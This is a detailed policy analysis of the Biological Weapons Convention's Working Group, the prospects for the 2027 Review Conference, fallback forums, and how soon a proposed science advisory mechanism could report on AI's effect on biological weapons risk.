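Only two of the last five Review Conferences, in 2006 and 2011, produced both a declaration and a programme on time. In more than four decades, the conferences have created one lasting institution, a secretariat that began with three posts. No Review Conference has adopted anything comparable to the package for 2027, which contains two standing bodies, a third set of talks and a budget at least twice as large.

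The Ad Hoc Group was supposed to finish the verification protocol before the Fifth Review Conference. In July 2001, after more than six years of talks, the United States told the group that it could not accept the draft. It argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and commercial secrets. The group worked by consensus, so the talks stopped. Some delegates wanted to go on without the United States, and Guthrie notes that they could have done so if the group had not needed consensus.

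The conference opened that November under Tibor Tóth of Hungary, who had also chaired the protocol talks. Delegates made good progress on the declaration. On the last afternoon, 7 December, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate and holding annual meetings instead. It had not warned its European allies. Most other delegations hoped to revive the talks and would not agree to end the mandate, so Tóth suspended the conference for a year to keep it from failing outright.

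When it resumed in November 2002, he offered a short plan for annual meetings from 2003 to 2005 on a few practical subjects, such as national laws and codes of conduct for scientists. He made clear that the only alternative was no agreement. Delegates adopted the plan within days. They neither used nor cancelled the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and they did not return to the declaration.

The protocol was a large text that had taken years to negotiate and was close to completion when one government rejected it, and the conference had nothing comparable to put in its place. Something similar could happen in 2027. But the protocol would have required governments to declare facilities and admit inspectors. The present package requires neither, so a government that dislikes the new bodies can accept them much more easily than it could have accepted the protocol.

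The 2022 review conference opened nine months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Guthrie describes some very positive moments before the politics of the final few days. Delegates examined proposals for science advice in some detail. In the last week, the drafters sought consensus through successive versions, each containing less than the one before. Only a two-sentence paragraph survived, in which states promised to develop a mechanism but specified no membership, budget or date. Guthrie also blames Iran for blocking tactics that considerably weakened the results of both the 2016 and 2022 conferences.

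Even so, Bencini called the outcome "a collective achievement" and told delegates in 2026 that it had broken a 21-year deadlock. His description is fair, since the conference put verification back on the agenda. It succeeded by mandating later talks on the hard questions. Negotiators have now spent four years on those questions and answered most of them, so delegates in 2027 would find it much harder to justify deferring decisions again.

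### The nuclear comparison

The most recent large test of consensus was the Review Conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed outcome. Like the BWC, the NPT has about 190 parties and is reviewed every five years. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, produced four versions of a draft but did not submit the last one for adoption, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

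The final obstacle was a passage on Iran. According to diplomats cited in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on wording that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that wording and objected to the removal of earlier language condemning attacks on its nuclear sites. In 2022 Russia had blocked the outcome over references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that NPT review conferences had never before failed three times in a row. He also thinks the president's very early first draft brought states remarkably close to agreement. This is some encouragement for a BWC conference that would begin with a text most delegates already know well.

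The last day of the NPT conference was less encouraging. After the main document failed, the United States proposed adopting seven paragraphs on the treaty's review process as a separate decision. Japan supported the idea, but Russia rejected it, and China said that taking one part of a package was "not feasible". The president found no consensus, so the conference did not adopt even those paragraphs. An attempt to rescue the science mechanism from a failing BWC conference would probably meet similar objections from some of the same governments.

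Governments would lose more from a failed Review Conference under the BWC than under the NPT. The NPT's safeguards inspectors work for a separate agency and continue their work whatever the outcome of a Review Conference. The BWC's secretariat and annual meetings will lapse unless the 2027 conference renews them, which gives delegates a strong reason to reach at least a minimal agreement.

The results of NPT review conferences have also been a poor guide to BWC results. The BWC conference of 2001 broke down a year after the NPT conference succeeded. The BWC conference of 2006 did well a year after the NPT conference failed, and in December 2022 the BWC conference reached its modest agreement although the NPT conference had failed that August.

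The recent record of arms talks in Geneva points to thin agreements. In November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban on autonomous weapons. They settled for a minimal agreement (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

### What so few cases can support

Seven of the nine BWC review conferences settled their next steps on time. If the nine were independent trials of the same thing, that record would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere between 40 and 97 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That assumption does not hold, because the 1980 conference reviewed a young treaty during the Cold War, and the later ones had different members, rules of thumb and disputes. Counting only the five since 2001 makes the cases more alike but leaves too small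 a sample.

The closest precedent for a Review Conference receiving a long negotiated package is 2001, when the package had already failed before delegates arrived. No Review Conference has opened with a finished plan for new institutions that every participating government had accepted the year before. If the Working Group adopts its report, the success rate of past conferences will therefore be little help in predicting the outcome, and the best evidence will be what governments did with this text in 2026.

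On that evidence, a conference that receives an adopted report would more likely than not create both mechanisms, probably with a smaller budget than the draft implies and with some rules unfinished. The main risks are a dispute over a current war and one government changing its position. Without an adopted report, the conference would more likely renew the secretariat, add annual meetings and perhaps agree to another mandate for talks. The chances of creating the mechanisms would then be better if the group had only run out of time and its members kept working through the spring.

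## Extending the Working Group or moving the work elsewhere

If delegates leave Geneva on 11 December without a report, they can ask for more time or look for another body to take over the work. Most of these options require consensus, which the delegates will have just failed to reach. The options that don't require it lie outside the Convention and cover much less of the package.

| Fallback | Who must agree | Earliest start |
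|---|---|---|
| Extra Working Group sessions | December 2026 annual meeting, by consensus | February 2027, or possibly 15 December 2026 |
| Renewed mandate | Tenth Review Conference, by consensus | Early 2028 |
| Decision by an annual meeting | Tenth Review Conference, then the annual meeting, both by consensus | 2028 |
| 1925 Geneva Protocol | The Protocol's own parties | Probably 2028 |
| UN Secretary-General's mechanism | Nobody, for its existing work | Already operating |
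| UN General Assembly | A majority of UN members | Late 2027 |
| Voluntary science panel | Only the governments that join | 2027 |

### Extra sessions in 2027

The 2022 conference gave the Working Group fifteen days a year until 2026 and none for 2027, but it did not say when the group would end. The group is to report "at the completion of its work", and that work is arguably incomplete while two pages remain unsettled. The annual meeting already sets the dates of the group's sessions and manages the programme's budget, so it would be the natural body to grant more time.

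The argument against this is that managing a four-year programme does not include adding a fifth year. States parties took a strict view of the limits in December 2025, when they moved meeting days from August to February rather than exceed the total for 2026.

Delegates have been more flexible at other times. The group was supposed to elect its Chair and Vice-Chairs for 2023 and 2024 only, but delegates agreed to keep them on for 2025. They made a bigger exception during the pandemic, when the next Review Conference missed the 2021 deadline set by the 2016 conference. According to the BWC Review Conference's 2022 Final Document, an annual meeting moved it to August 2022, "exceptionally and without setting a precedent", and a preparatory committee then moved it to November. Both bodies rank below a Review Conference, but they changed its timetable because nobody objected.

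An extension would probably be lawful on the same terms. If every government accepts a session in 2027, none could complain that the annual meeting exceeded its powers. But the mandate provides no way to overrule a government that objects.

Russia might not object to an extension. In 2024 it insisted that the group finish a single report on all seven topics before anything went to a conference, so it would have little reason to deny the group time to finish. But Russia also wants to keep the annual meeting's powers narrow, and an extension would expand them.

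The procedure could be quick. In 2025 the Chair, Frederico Meyer, announced the February 2026 session on a Friday, and the annual meeting confirmed it the following Monday, even though the meeting had failed to adopt its own rules. The session opened eight weeks later. On that timetable the Working Group could meet again in February 2027.

Funding might delay an extension. States had already approved the budget for the February 2026 session, but a session in 2027 would need a new one, and the UN must have the cash before a meeting can open. Another week would cost only about $150,000, based on the rate of about $30,000 a day that the secretariat quoted for the verification talks. Holding it just before or after the preparatory committee in April would give governments more time to pay and save their experts a trip.

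The annual meeting, which runs for three days from 14 to 16 December, offers an even earlier opportunity. In 2025 it used only one day, and Meyer held consultations on the remaining days because states had already paid for the room and the interpreters. When Belgium pointed out that its experts had gone home, Meyer suggested that they follow on UN WebTV, but Russia blocked this because the consultations were informal. CBW Events reported some progress but no breakthroughs.

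States could go further this year and formally give the last two days to the Working Group, which could then adopt its report on 16 December. That would also exceed the group's fifteen days, so it would need consensus. Delegations that want this option should keep their experts in Geneva.

Meyer, or anyone else delegations trust, could also keep holding informal meetings through the spring without permission from any conference. Those meetings could settle wording on science advice, cooperation and verification, but they could not adopt a report. A formal session could adopt one, but it would still only produce recommendations for the Review Conference.

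### Whether more time would help

Delegates have used extra time well so far, raising the agreed share of the draft from about half in December 2025 to more than nine-tenths in August 2026. It would be hard to defend ending the work to save $150,000 when only two pages remain to be agreed.

Diplomats are also leaving the negotiations. Leonardo Bencini, president of the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he saw few people from that year, according to the United Nations transcript. A short extension would let the diplomats who wrote the compromises finish them. After a gap of a year or two, their successors would have to learn the reasons for each sentence's wording.

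One argument against extending the Working Group is that governments make their final compromises only under time pressure, so a government that expects another session has a reason to save its concessions for it. This may already have happened once. Guthrie noted in December 2025 that an adopted report would have put considerable pressure on states to hold a proper annual meeting, and that this pressure disappeared once the group was due to reconvene.

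An extension may also reward the governments that used up the time. During the December 2025 session, Russia took the floor more often than any other delegation, to propose changes or respond to other delegations' amendments. Guthrie wrote that Russia might care a great deal about the quality of the report, or might be stalling to avoid blocking consensus openly, and that even from inside the room he could not easily tell which. More time would help in the first case but would give Russia another week to stall in the second.

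Iran also took up time by proposing amendments reflecting positions that no other delegation had supported in earlier sessions. At Canada's suggestion, the Chair did not accept amendments that only one delegation wanted. "Consensus here is not a veto," Meyer told the room. This practice reduced the number of paragraphs that delegates had to put aside, but a lone delegation can still refuse the whole report at the last step.

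The terms of an extension therefore matter more than its length. States could limit the extra session to bracketed text, keep Canada's rule and set an end date before the August preparatory committee. They should also wait until Friday's session has failed to offer an extension, since promising one earlier in the week would reduce the pressure to agree, and that pressure might make an extension unnecessary.

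Within those limits, an extension is worth having if delegates run out of time with a few sentences still to be agreed. If one government has rejected the report outright, another week of talks is unlikely to change its position, and the other governments would do better to spend the money preparing for the Review Conference.

### A new mandate from the Review Conference

The Tenth Review Conference would have clear authority to renew the Working Group or create a successor, and the group's mandate could again cover all seven topics. The conference could also create one of the two mechanisms and send the other back for more work, though the link between them makes that unlikely.

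The new group could start fairly soon after the review conference. In the last cycle, the Working Group held its organisational meeting three months after the conference and its first substantive session eight months after it. If the next conference closes in December 2027, the same schedule would put these meetings in March and August 2028. Delegates with a nearly finished draft could skip most of the early stages, which in 2023 included thirteen panel discussions.

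Under a mandate like the present one, the group's finished report would have to wait for the Eleventh Review Conference, due by 2032, or for a Special Conference. That would delay science advice and cooperation by up to five years over wording that delegates might settle in a few weeks.

UNIDIR's *Potential Outcomes 9th BWC RevCon* (2023) sets out three broad choices for a Review Conference. States can continue with annual discussions, adopt a new work programme that reports to the next conference, or start negotiations. UNIDIR says annual discussions have "diminishing value to all involved". In 2022 states chose something close to the work programme. A decision to do so again would be easy to draft, but states would have to ask their treasuries to fund the same work a second time.

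On 21 August 2026, his last working day in Geneva, Bencini warned that the process "risks imploding" and said that states would go back to their position in 2021 rather than 2022. In 2022 they had a fresh mandate and four years to use it, whereas in 2021 their annual discussions had ended without agreed results and verification was not on the agenda.

Nine days later, Guthrie expressed the same doubt in CBW Events about four more years of funding. In December 2024, he had already asked whether states would keep committing people and money to meetings with so few visible results.

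Sixty more days of meetings would cost about $1.8 million at the secretariat's rate, which is little when split among 190 countries over four years. Finding staff is harder, because several delegations usually have only one person available to follow everything.

"Imploding" may still be too strong a word. States parties returned to annual meetings after the protocol talks collapsed in 2001, and they agreed on a programme in 2017 after failing to do so in 2016. The more likely result of failure is a few days of discussion a year that few governments would fight over or send experts to.

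States would more readily accept a renewal if it lasted one year, covered only the open paragraphs and named a body that could act on the result before 2032. The conference would then need a functioning annual meeting.

States could also, in theory, reconvene the Ad Hoc Group, which negotiated the failed protocol under a 1994 mandate. The 2022 conference stated that creating the Working Group did not change that mandate. But states would need consensus on dates and money, and the Ad Hoc Group's task was to negotiate a legally binding instrument, so reconvening it would be a slow way to get a science committee.

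### Handing the decision to an annual meeting

States parties have once used an annual meeting to settle a matter that a Review Conference had left unresolved. In November 2016 the Eighth Review Conference failed to agree on a programme of work. BWPP's *The 2017 Meeting of States Parties* (2017) reports that Iran in particular had pushed for a minimal outcome, apparently because it wanted a legally binding instrument with verification and thought more discussion meetings would distract from that goal.

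The conference agreed to hold an annual meeting of up to five days in December 2017, "with a view to reaching consensus on an intersessional process". Guthrie called that meeting the last chance for a programme before 2021.

Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the Convention's depositaries, prepared for it together and submitted a joint paper. The paper's structure and language shaped the outcome, according to Hart's SIPRI yearbook chapter, *Biological arms control*. Governments welcomed the paper as an unusual piece of diplomacy, given the tensions between the three countries.

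On 8 December 2017, the Meeting of States Parties agreed on twelve days of meetings a year from 2018 to 2020. The United Nations' *Report of the Meeting of States Parties* (2017) lists eight of those days for experts: two each for cooperation, science, and emergency assistance, one for national implementation, and one for strengthening the Convention as an institution, "through possible additional legal measures or other measures". Iran had wanted a binding instrument but got only this reference to legal measures, which the 2016 document had lacked.

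The precedent is only partly encouraging. An annual meeting can take a major decision if a conference tells it to, but the meeting in this case decided only what to discuss. Hart points out that the programme had no power to take decisions, and the 2022 conference recorded its regret that states had reached no consensus on the outcomes of the expert meetings. No annual meeting has created a body with its own staff and members.

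The process was also slow. States agreed on the programme a year after the conference, and the first expert meetings took place in the second half of 2018. If in December 2027 the Tenth Review Conference referred the package to the annual meeting, and states kept to the same pace, they would decide on it in December 2028 and begin work in 2029. The conference could reduce the delay by scheduling the annual meeting for spring 2028.

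Annual meetings have become much weaker since 2017. Under rule 44 of the rules of procedure, states admit international and non-governmental organisations as observers. The rule's paragraphs on those organisations do not mention speaking, but states have long let them speak. Russia says a statement by NATO at the 2022 conference broke with that practice. Bencini, who was presiding, denies that it did.

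The dispute stopped the annual meeting in December 2023. Russia first objected to a programme that gave non-governmental organisations time to speak in an informal session. It then said it would accept the rules only if everyone applied them exactly as written. BWPP's *The opening day of the BWC MSP* (2023) reports that nearly 40 delegations spoke against Russia's position on the programme. Cuba and Nicaragua came closest to supporting Russia on the rules, but they asked only for consultations.

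Delegates held no plenary the next day. On the evening of the third day they moved to another room, without interpreters. At nine o'clock a timer cut off the projector and audio equipment to save costs, and they had to raise their voices to be heard (BWPP, *The closing day of the 2023 BWC MSP*, 2023). They had managed to agree on the dates for 2024.

In 2024 delegates accepted a chair whose "only purpose" was to get a report adopted. In 2025 Russia repeated its objections. A break for consultations, planned for 20 minutes, lasted 90, and the chair then announced that the meeting would be purely procedural. Governments submitted their prepared speeches as working papers.

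SIPRI describes Russia's conduct in the 2023 meetings as part of a "campaign to undermine the international architecture against biological weapons". Guthrie is more cautious about Russia's motives but notes that it has raised similar objections in other Geneva disarmament bodies, so the NATO speech cannot be the whole explanation. Russia also took part in the 2017 agreement, which shows that it has not always wanted these meetings to fail.

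The Working Group kept going through all this because the 2022 conference had set its rules in advance. CBW Events reported that Russia still questioned the observers' role in the Group, but in 2024 joined the agreement to let six international organisations attend. The 2017 programme had likewise set the rules for every meeting from 2018 to 2020. The 2022 conference did not do this for the annual meetings, so each one has had to adopt its own rules, and Russia has been able to block them each time.

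One sentence in the 2027 decisions could close that gap, though Russia would have to accept it and delegates could still lose hours to points of order. Handing unfinished work to an annual meeting without that sentence would be close to abandoning the work. If the sentence were adopted and the conference gave a clear instruction, an annual meeting could in principle set up the science and cooperation mechanisms and start the verification talks, but it could not impose inspections on anyone.

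### Work outside the Convention

Guthrie reported in August that some delegates, though not whole delegations, were talking quietly about using a different forum. In 2017, he had forecast that if states failed to agree on a programme, governments would hold meetings on particular topics as needed, possibly away from Geneva, and Geneva's diplomats would lose influence over the subject. States did agree that year, so his forecast was not tested.

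The forums differ in what they could take on.

| Forum | Science advice | Cooperation | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | Advice that helps to investigate alleged use | None | Investigation of alleged use |
| Secretary-General's mechanism | Expertise for investigations | Some training and laboratory links | Investigation of alleged use |
| General Assembly | A study or panel for all UN members | Appeals for funds | Studies, but no inspections |
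| Voluntary panel | Full assessments without official standing | Whatever its members fund | Research on methods, but no access to sites |

Guthrie calls the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice for moving the work elsewhere. It bans the use of biological weapons, so its parties could reasonably take up investigations of alleged use and the scientific advice that investigators need. It has no equivalent of the Convention's Article X, so its parties would not have to balance a science body against a cooperation fund.

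That is an advantage mainly for countries that did not want the fund. The science half of the bargain would move to a treaty under which developing countries are owed nothing in return, and many of them would probably stay away. The Protocol also has no regular meetings or secretariat, so someone would have to call its parties together and find the money, which makes 2028 an optimistic date. And it does not cover a laboratory that develops a weapon without using it. According to CBW Events, the Convention's negotiators argued over whether to include a ban on use, because some feared that this would weaken the Protocol.

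**The UN Secretary-General's mechanism** can already investigate alleged uses of chemical or biological weapons. As of 2017, the year Hart's chapter covers, it had last been used in 2013, at the Syrian government's request. Governments can strengthen it without waiting for a conference. Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory has run workshops on a network of laboratories that could analyse samples for the mechanism, and Germany's Robert Koch Institute has held a workshop for reference laboratories.

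This is probably the best use of money if the Geneva talks fail, because a credible investigation after an attack would matter whatever happens to the Convention. But investigators would arrive only after someone alleged an attack, and the mechanism would not give governments regular advice on new science or check whether a country was keeping a secret stockpile.

**The General Assembly** can decide by vote, whereas the Convention's bodies in practice decide by consensus. It could adopt a resolution asking the Secretary-General to appoint a panel of scientists and publish its findings for all UN members, including the few outside the Convention, such as Israel. Supporters could propose the resolution in the session that opens in September 2027, and the panel could start work in 2028.

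The Assembly could not make the panel part of the Convention or charge its costs to states parties as such. Supporters of a panel would do better to put it in a separate resolution, because a contested vote might damage agreement on the Assembly's regular resolution on the Convention. The Assembly adopted the latest one without a vote on 1 December 2025, and it asks the Secretary-General to keep providing services for the decisions of Review Conferences.

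**A voluntary science panel** could start soonest, since it needs only funding from a few governments and an institution to host it. UNIDIR already holds dialogues on how science and technology could strengthen the Convention. A panel would go further by choosing members, studying set questions and publishing its answers. It could test the working methods in the draft annex before the Review Conference, as Meyer had wanted the official mechanism to do in 2025.

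The panel's weakness would be its membership. More than 25 countries co-sponsored a 2022 paper by Canada and the Netherlands proposing a temporary experts group, but Nigeria was almost the only developing country among them. A panel with similar backers could produce excellent science and still be seen as a Western group. Governments that suspect the official mechanism of serving rich countries might then cite the panel as proof, or say that it made an official body unnecessary.

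Its founders could reduce that risk by recruiting scientists from Africa, Asia and Latin America before they announce it, and by paying those scientists' costs and funding laboratory training. They could also write into its terms that it will close once states parties create their own mechanism.

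## When a science advisory body could start work on AI

An official science mechanism would take longer to set up than a voluntary panel, but every state party could take part in it and would share its costs. For now, delegates hear about artificial intelligence mostly outside formal sessions. On 20 August 2026 the Simon Institute for Long-Term Governance, a Geneva think tank, held a side event on frontier AI as a biological risk an hour before the plenary opened. The International Science Council (2025), which represents scientific organisations worldwide, notes that the Convention has relied on ad hoc expert panels and occasional papers from national delegations. Governments with plenty of scientists can manage with these, but the Council argues that a dedicated mechanism would give the others timely advice too.

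### What delegates have agreed

Each state party could nominate one expert to the Review Group, which would make a first, general assessment of the year's topics. The smaller Reporting Committee would then study the same topics and write findings and recommendations. Under the BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft, the committee's members could come from universities, research institutes, the biological industry, or defence and military organisations. Preference would go to candidates who already know how the Convention works, which favours biologists and arms control specialists over people who build AI models. AI specialists could more easily join a temporary working group, which can have up to 15 members, including outsiders.

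The table shows where the main elements stood after the August 2026 session. "Agreed" means agreed provisionally, like everything else in the report.

| Element | What the text provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Review Group | Open to all states parties; four days a year in Geneva | Agreed |
| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts; two three-day meetings a year, plus informal online meetings | Mostly agreed; geography, gender and "by consensus" open |
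| Temporary working groups | Limited to a specific time; 60 days' notice before a new group meets, or less if its members agree | Agreed |
| Topics | The Review Conference assigns them; states parties may approve others | Agreed, but not whether the conference must choose broad themes "by consensus" |
| Chair and two vice-chairs | The Review Group picks them each year from its own members | Mostly agreed; two passages in brackets |
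| Reports | Yearly to states parties; a five-year compilation for the Review Conference | Agreed |
| Conflicts of interest | Each expert submits a statement | Open |
| Mandate | The Review Conference decides whether to renew it | Agreed, except "by consensus" |

Accounts differ on who writes the yearly report. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan, which led the talks, told the plenary that the Reporting Committee would prepare it and send it to states parties. According to CBW Events, the Review Group would do the reporting. The difference matters little if both bodies exist, but it would matter a great deal if only the Review Group did.

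Delegates wrote the 60-day rule with urgent questions in mind. An earlier proposal had allowed for an "emergency meeting". That term would have started an argument about what counts as an emergency, so in February they let the members of a temporary group agree to meet sooner. In August they accepted that such groups "may be established for a specific time", which leaves open whether states parties would still approve each one by not objecting.

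### Who could put AI on the agenda

In the October 2025 draft, neither the section on science measures nor the annex on the science mechanism mentions AI. The section refers to "emerging and converging technologies", and the annex covers advice on developments that could pose a significant risk for purposes contrary to the Convention. AI models that help people to design or make pathogens clearly fit both descriptions. Leaving AI out of the text does not narrow the mechanism's remit, and a list of named technologies would date quickly, but it does mean that somebody has to raise the subject.

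The safest way to get AI onto the Review Group's agenda is for the Review Conference to assign it. Under the paragraph that delegates accepted on 21 August, the group would discuss the topics the conference assigns, "as well as any additional topic approved by state parties", in the wording read out earlier that week. That wording does not specify where states parties would approve a topic or what would happen if one of them objected.

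Delegates made another change on 19 August that could help. The mechanism was to monitor scientific developments and report on them to states parties "upon their request". South Korea proposed deleting those three words, and the plenary agreed, provided the mechanism's work stays consistent with its terms of reference. Experts may therefore be able to report on a development that no government has asked about. The October draft would also let any member add an item to their own body's agenda if the item falls within the mandate. If that rule is kept, one expert could get AI discussed, though probably not studied in depth.

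### A committee that needs a chair who needs a committee

In February 2026 delegates began to favour a two-step method for choosing the Reporting Committee. Governments would nominate candidates, and the mechanism's chair would then consult states parties and compile a list of "members-elect" for the Review Conference to adopt as a package. This would let the conference avoid up to 25 separate arguments about individuals. But CBW Events pointed out that the method cannot work the first time, because the chair must be in office before the conference opens and only the conference can create the mechanism.

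The August text adds to the circular dependency, because the Review Group now picks the chair from its own members and so has to exist first. Many delegations also want the Reporting Committee's members to come from the Review Group. According to the United Nations transcript, the United States said on 21 August that it had assumed this also applied to the list of replacement candidates. Russia answered that replacements could be experts from outside the group.

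If states followed these rules to the letter from December 2027, they would have to do things in this order:

1. The Review Conference creates the mechanism.
2. Governments have 60 days to name their experts for the Review Group.
3. The Review Group meets and picks a chair.
4. The chair consults governments and compiles the list for the Reporting Committee.
5. The next Review Conference, in 2032, approves the list.

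The October draft avoided most of this by splitting the appointments between a Special Conference and a Review Conference. That could still work if a Special Conference met in June 2027. Governments would have until August to nominate experts, and the chair would have the autumn to compile a list for the Review Conference. Without a Special Conference, a single meeting would have to make all the appointments.

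Richard Guthrie of CBW Events thought the case for a one-off arrangement appeared strong. The October draft already contains part of one, a request for the president of the founding conference to help set up the mechanism with the secretariat's support. It also staggers the first experts' terms so that they do not all leave together, with a lottery to decide who serves two years and who serves three.

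The easiest solution may be to use the October draft's method for the first committee. It lets each state party present candidates directly to the Review Conference, which chooses among them after consultations. This method doesn't involve the mechanism's chair, so it can be used before there is one. The conference could create the mechanism and appoint the committee on the same afternoon. If delegates insist on drawing the committee from the Review Group, they could treat the experts whom governments have already nominated as the group's first members.

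This only works if the names are ready, but the secretariat can keep a list of candidates before the body exists. Somebody must also consult governments about the balance of regions and specialities. The conference's president-designate is the obvious person to do this, but one chosen as late as August would have about three months to settle a list that delegates have been arguing over since February.

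Early nominations would also solve a smaller problem in the October draft. Under that draft, the Review Group must meet within 90 days of the Review Conference, but governments have 60 days to nominate experts and the list must be available 45 days before the meeting, which adds up to 105 days. Under the August wording, the Review Group begins work once the 60 days have passed, which is more feasible, provided there is money for the meeting.

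### One question, from request to report

Suppose that several governments decide in December 2026 that they want an official answer to the question of how far AI models lower the barriers to misusing biology. How soon they could get it depends on the route. The dates below rest on these assumptions:

- The Tenth Review Conference runs from 29 November to 17 December 2027, and the Eleventh ends in December 2032.
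- An annual meeting takes place every December, including after 2027.
- Once a committee exists, it needs about a year to collect its money, meet and report.
- Whoever assigns the topics includes AI among the first ones.

On the fastest schedule, the secretariat collects nominations in spring 2027. In December the conference creates the mechanism, appoints the committee, assigns the topic and approves a budget for 2028. The Review Group meets for four days in July 2028, after enough governments have paid their bills. The Reporting Committee meets in September and November and sends its report to states parties in December 2028.

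That committee would have had six formal days for all its topics. If the conference assigned it three topics, AI would get about two days. Informal online meetings could add to this. The paragraph allowing them stayed in the text only because South Korea objected when Russia proposed deleting it.

A temporary working group could study AI in more depth but would take longer. The committee could recommend one at its September meeting. If the silence procedure took 30 days, which is another assumption, and the group then gave the full 60 days' notice, it would first meet in mid-December 2028. If its study took a year, it would report in December 2029.

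| What happens | Mechanism created | Committee appointed | First report on AI | Wait from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2027 conference adopts the mechanism with start-up rules | December 2027 | December 2027 | December 2028 | 2 years |
| It adopts the mechanism without them, but the 2028 annual meeting may appoint the committee | December 2027 | December 2028 | December 2029 | 3 years |
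| It adopts the mechanism without them, and only a Review Conference may appoint the committee | December 2027 | December 2032 | December 2033 | 7 years |
| The Working Group gets a short extension and finishes before the 2027 conference, which adopts the mechanism with start-up rules | December 2027 | December 2027 | December 2028 | 2 years |
| The 2027 conference renews the talks and lets the 2028 annual meeting adopt the result, with start-up rules | December 2028 | December 2028 | December 2029 | 3 years |
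| States agree on nothing before 2032, then adopt the mechanism with start-up rules | December 2032 | December 2032 | December 2033 | 7 years |

A short extension would not delay the start, because the conference could not act before late 2027 anyway. A one-year renewal would delay it by a year, if the annual meeting is both allowed and able to decide. If the renewed talks had to report to the Eleventh Review Conference instead, the delay would last until December 2033.

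In the third row, the mechanism is created in 2027, but its committee would report no sooner than if states had gone another five years without agreeing on anything.

The Review Group could at least meet in the meantime and discuss AI for four days a year. Under the October draft, it would produce a broad annual review for the Reporting Committee to use. If CBW Events is right that the Review Group now reports directly to states parties, governments would receive something from it, perhaps by the end of 2028, but not the committee's findings and recommendations. States could not use the procedure for filling vacancies to appoint a whole committee, because replacements must come from a list of up to ten people that the Review Conference also has to approve.

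Governments that want scientific input sooner could use a measure in the October draft. It tasks the secretariat with gathering views from a regionally balanced set of scientists and, where appropriate, holding expert panels, within existing resources. A panel on AI could therefore meet in 2028 without a chair, a committee or a new budget line. The panel would produce presentations rather than agreed advice, but delegates could question the speakers.

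### How much AI could change in the meantime

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the third day of the Ninth Review Conference. Two weeks later the conference promised a mechanism to advise on science, but when the Working Group met in August 2026, delegates had still not agreed on how to choose the experts. At that meeting, Meyer told delegates about recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned of a growing gap between what the technology can do and governments' ability to prevent its misuse, and said their work mattered because it could close that gap.

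Leading AI developers released new flagship models every few months in 2025 and 2026. If they release two generations a year from now on, probably a cautious assumption, a report in December 2028 would appear after four more generations, and one in December 2033 after fourteen. Even on the fastest schedule, developers might replace the models the Review Group discussed in July before the committee reported in December.

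The committee should therefore use its six days to identify which steps in making a biological weapon still depend on hands-on skill, specialised equipment or materials that suppliers control, and what evidence would show that AI had removed one of those obstacles. Testing named models and publishing their scores would waste that time, because the scores would probably go out of date sooner. Governments could check later models against the committee's findings, and the committee could report each year which obstacles had weakened.

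The way diplomats word a request shapes the advice they get, and the experts may know something important that the diplomats do not. Guthrie warned in February that diplomats without experience of science advice often imagine a simple sequence in which they ask, experts answer and governments act. A request to assess "the risks of AI" would probably get a general survey. It would be more useful to ask for a comparison of what a trained microbiologist and a novice can each do with a model's help, but diplomats may not think of it. The experts need some freedom to rewrite the question, and detailed rules about reporting would make that harder.

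Seven years is too long to wait. Two or three years is slow but tolerable, because the first report would matter less than having a group in place that could update it. The 60-day notice period is one of the few parts of the design that is nearly as fast as AI development, but a temporary group could use it only if the committee already existed to recommend creating the group.

### How much the advice would matter

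The mechanism would only advise. It could conclude that AI developers should test their models for biological misuse, but no government would have to require such tests. Even the Convention itself does not directly bind developers, because it applies only to states.

The same is true of most science advice governments use, and they sometimes act on it. Under the October draft, the secretariat could post findings online and send them to national contact points, so a health ministry or a regulator could read them without waiting for a conference. The experts would also advise on national and international governance of science and technology, so they could discuss safeguards on AI models as well as the biology. For a country with no AI specialists in government, this could be the only assessment that its own expert had helped to prepare. The largest AI powers would learn less from it, since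 they can consult their own laboratories and intelligence agencies. For them, the main benefit would be that other governments were working from the same facts.

Those facts may be hard to get. The companies that build AI models hold much of the best evidence on what the models can do in biology, and the mechanism could only ask for it. The October draft provides for closed meetings and for inviting industry experts to temporary groups, both of which would help. But the people who know the models best often work for the developers, which is a good reason to settle the paragraph on conflicts of interest before anyone studies AI. A published report that explained exactly where AI helps most could also be useful to someone planning an attack, so the experts might have to leave out some of their strongest evidence.

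Consensus could weaken the advice further. Each of the two standing bodies and any temporary group would have to agree a text by consensus, giving cautious members up to three chances to soften a conclusion, though including minority views would reduce the effect. On AI, setting out two opposing judgements and the evidence for each might represent expert opinion more honestly than a single agreed sentence. Some delegates have talked of "factual" reports, apparently meaning short summaries of the discussion without recommendations. If the mechanism produced only those, governments would learn that experts disagreed but would get no advice on how to respond.

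A government that wanted to avoid scrutiny would find it easier to block a study than to change its findings. It could refuse to accept AI as a theme at the Review Conference, or object under the silence procedure when the chair proposed a temporary group. Supporters should therefore get AI, or a theme broad enough to include it, into the 2027 decision that creates the body, while every government still wants something from the package.

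The experts' independence is also in doubt. Governments would nominate them, although they would serve as individuals. According to the United Nations transcript, Canada accepted in February that all states parties should pay the committee's costs, but reserved the right to revisit this if the experts turned out to be government representatives.

The record of the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is somewhat reassuring. Poland's delegate, who had previous experience with the board, told the August session that it had worked for years and had been "really successful", according to the United Nations transcript. Panama described the board's rule on conflicts of interest, under which a member with a conflict must either stay out of the activity concerned or withdraw from all related work. Poland added that members may also report a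 colleague's possible conflict. India was more wary and suggested that experience under the Chemical Weapons Convention had raised concerns about politicised accusations. Neither Poland nor India described a particular case, and Poland's favourable account came from a government that wanted similar rules for the new body.

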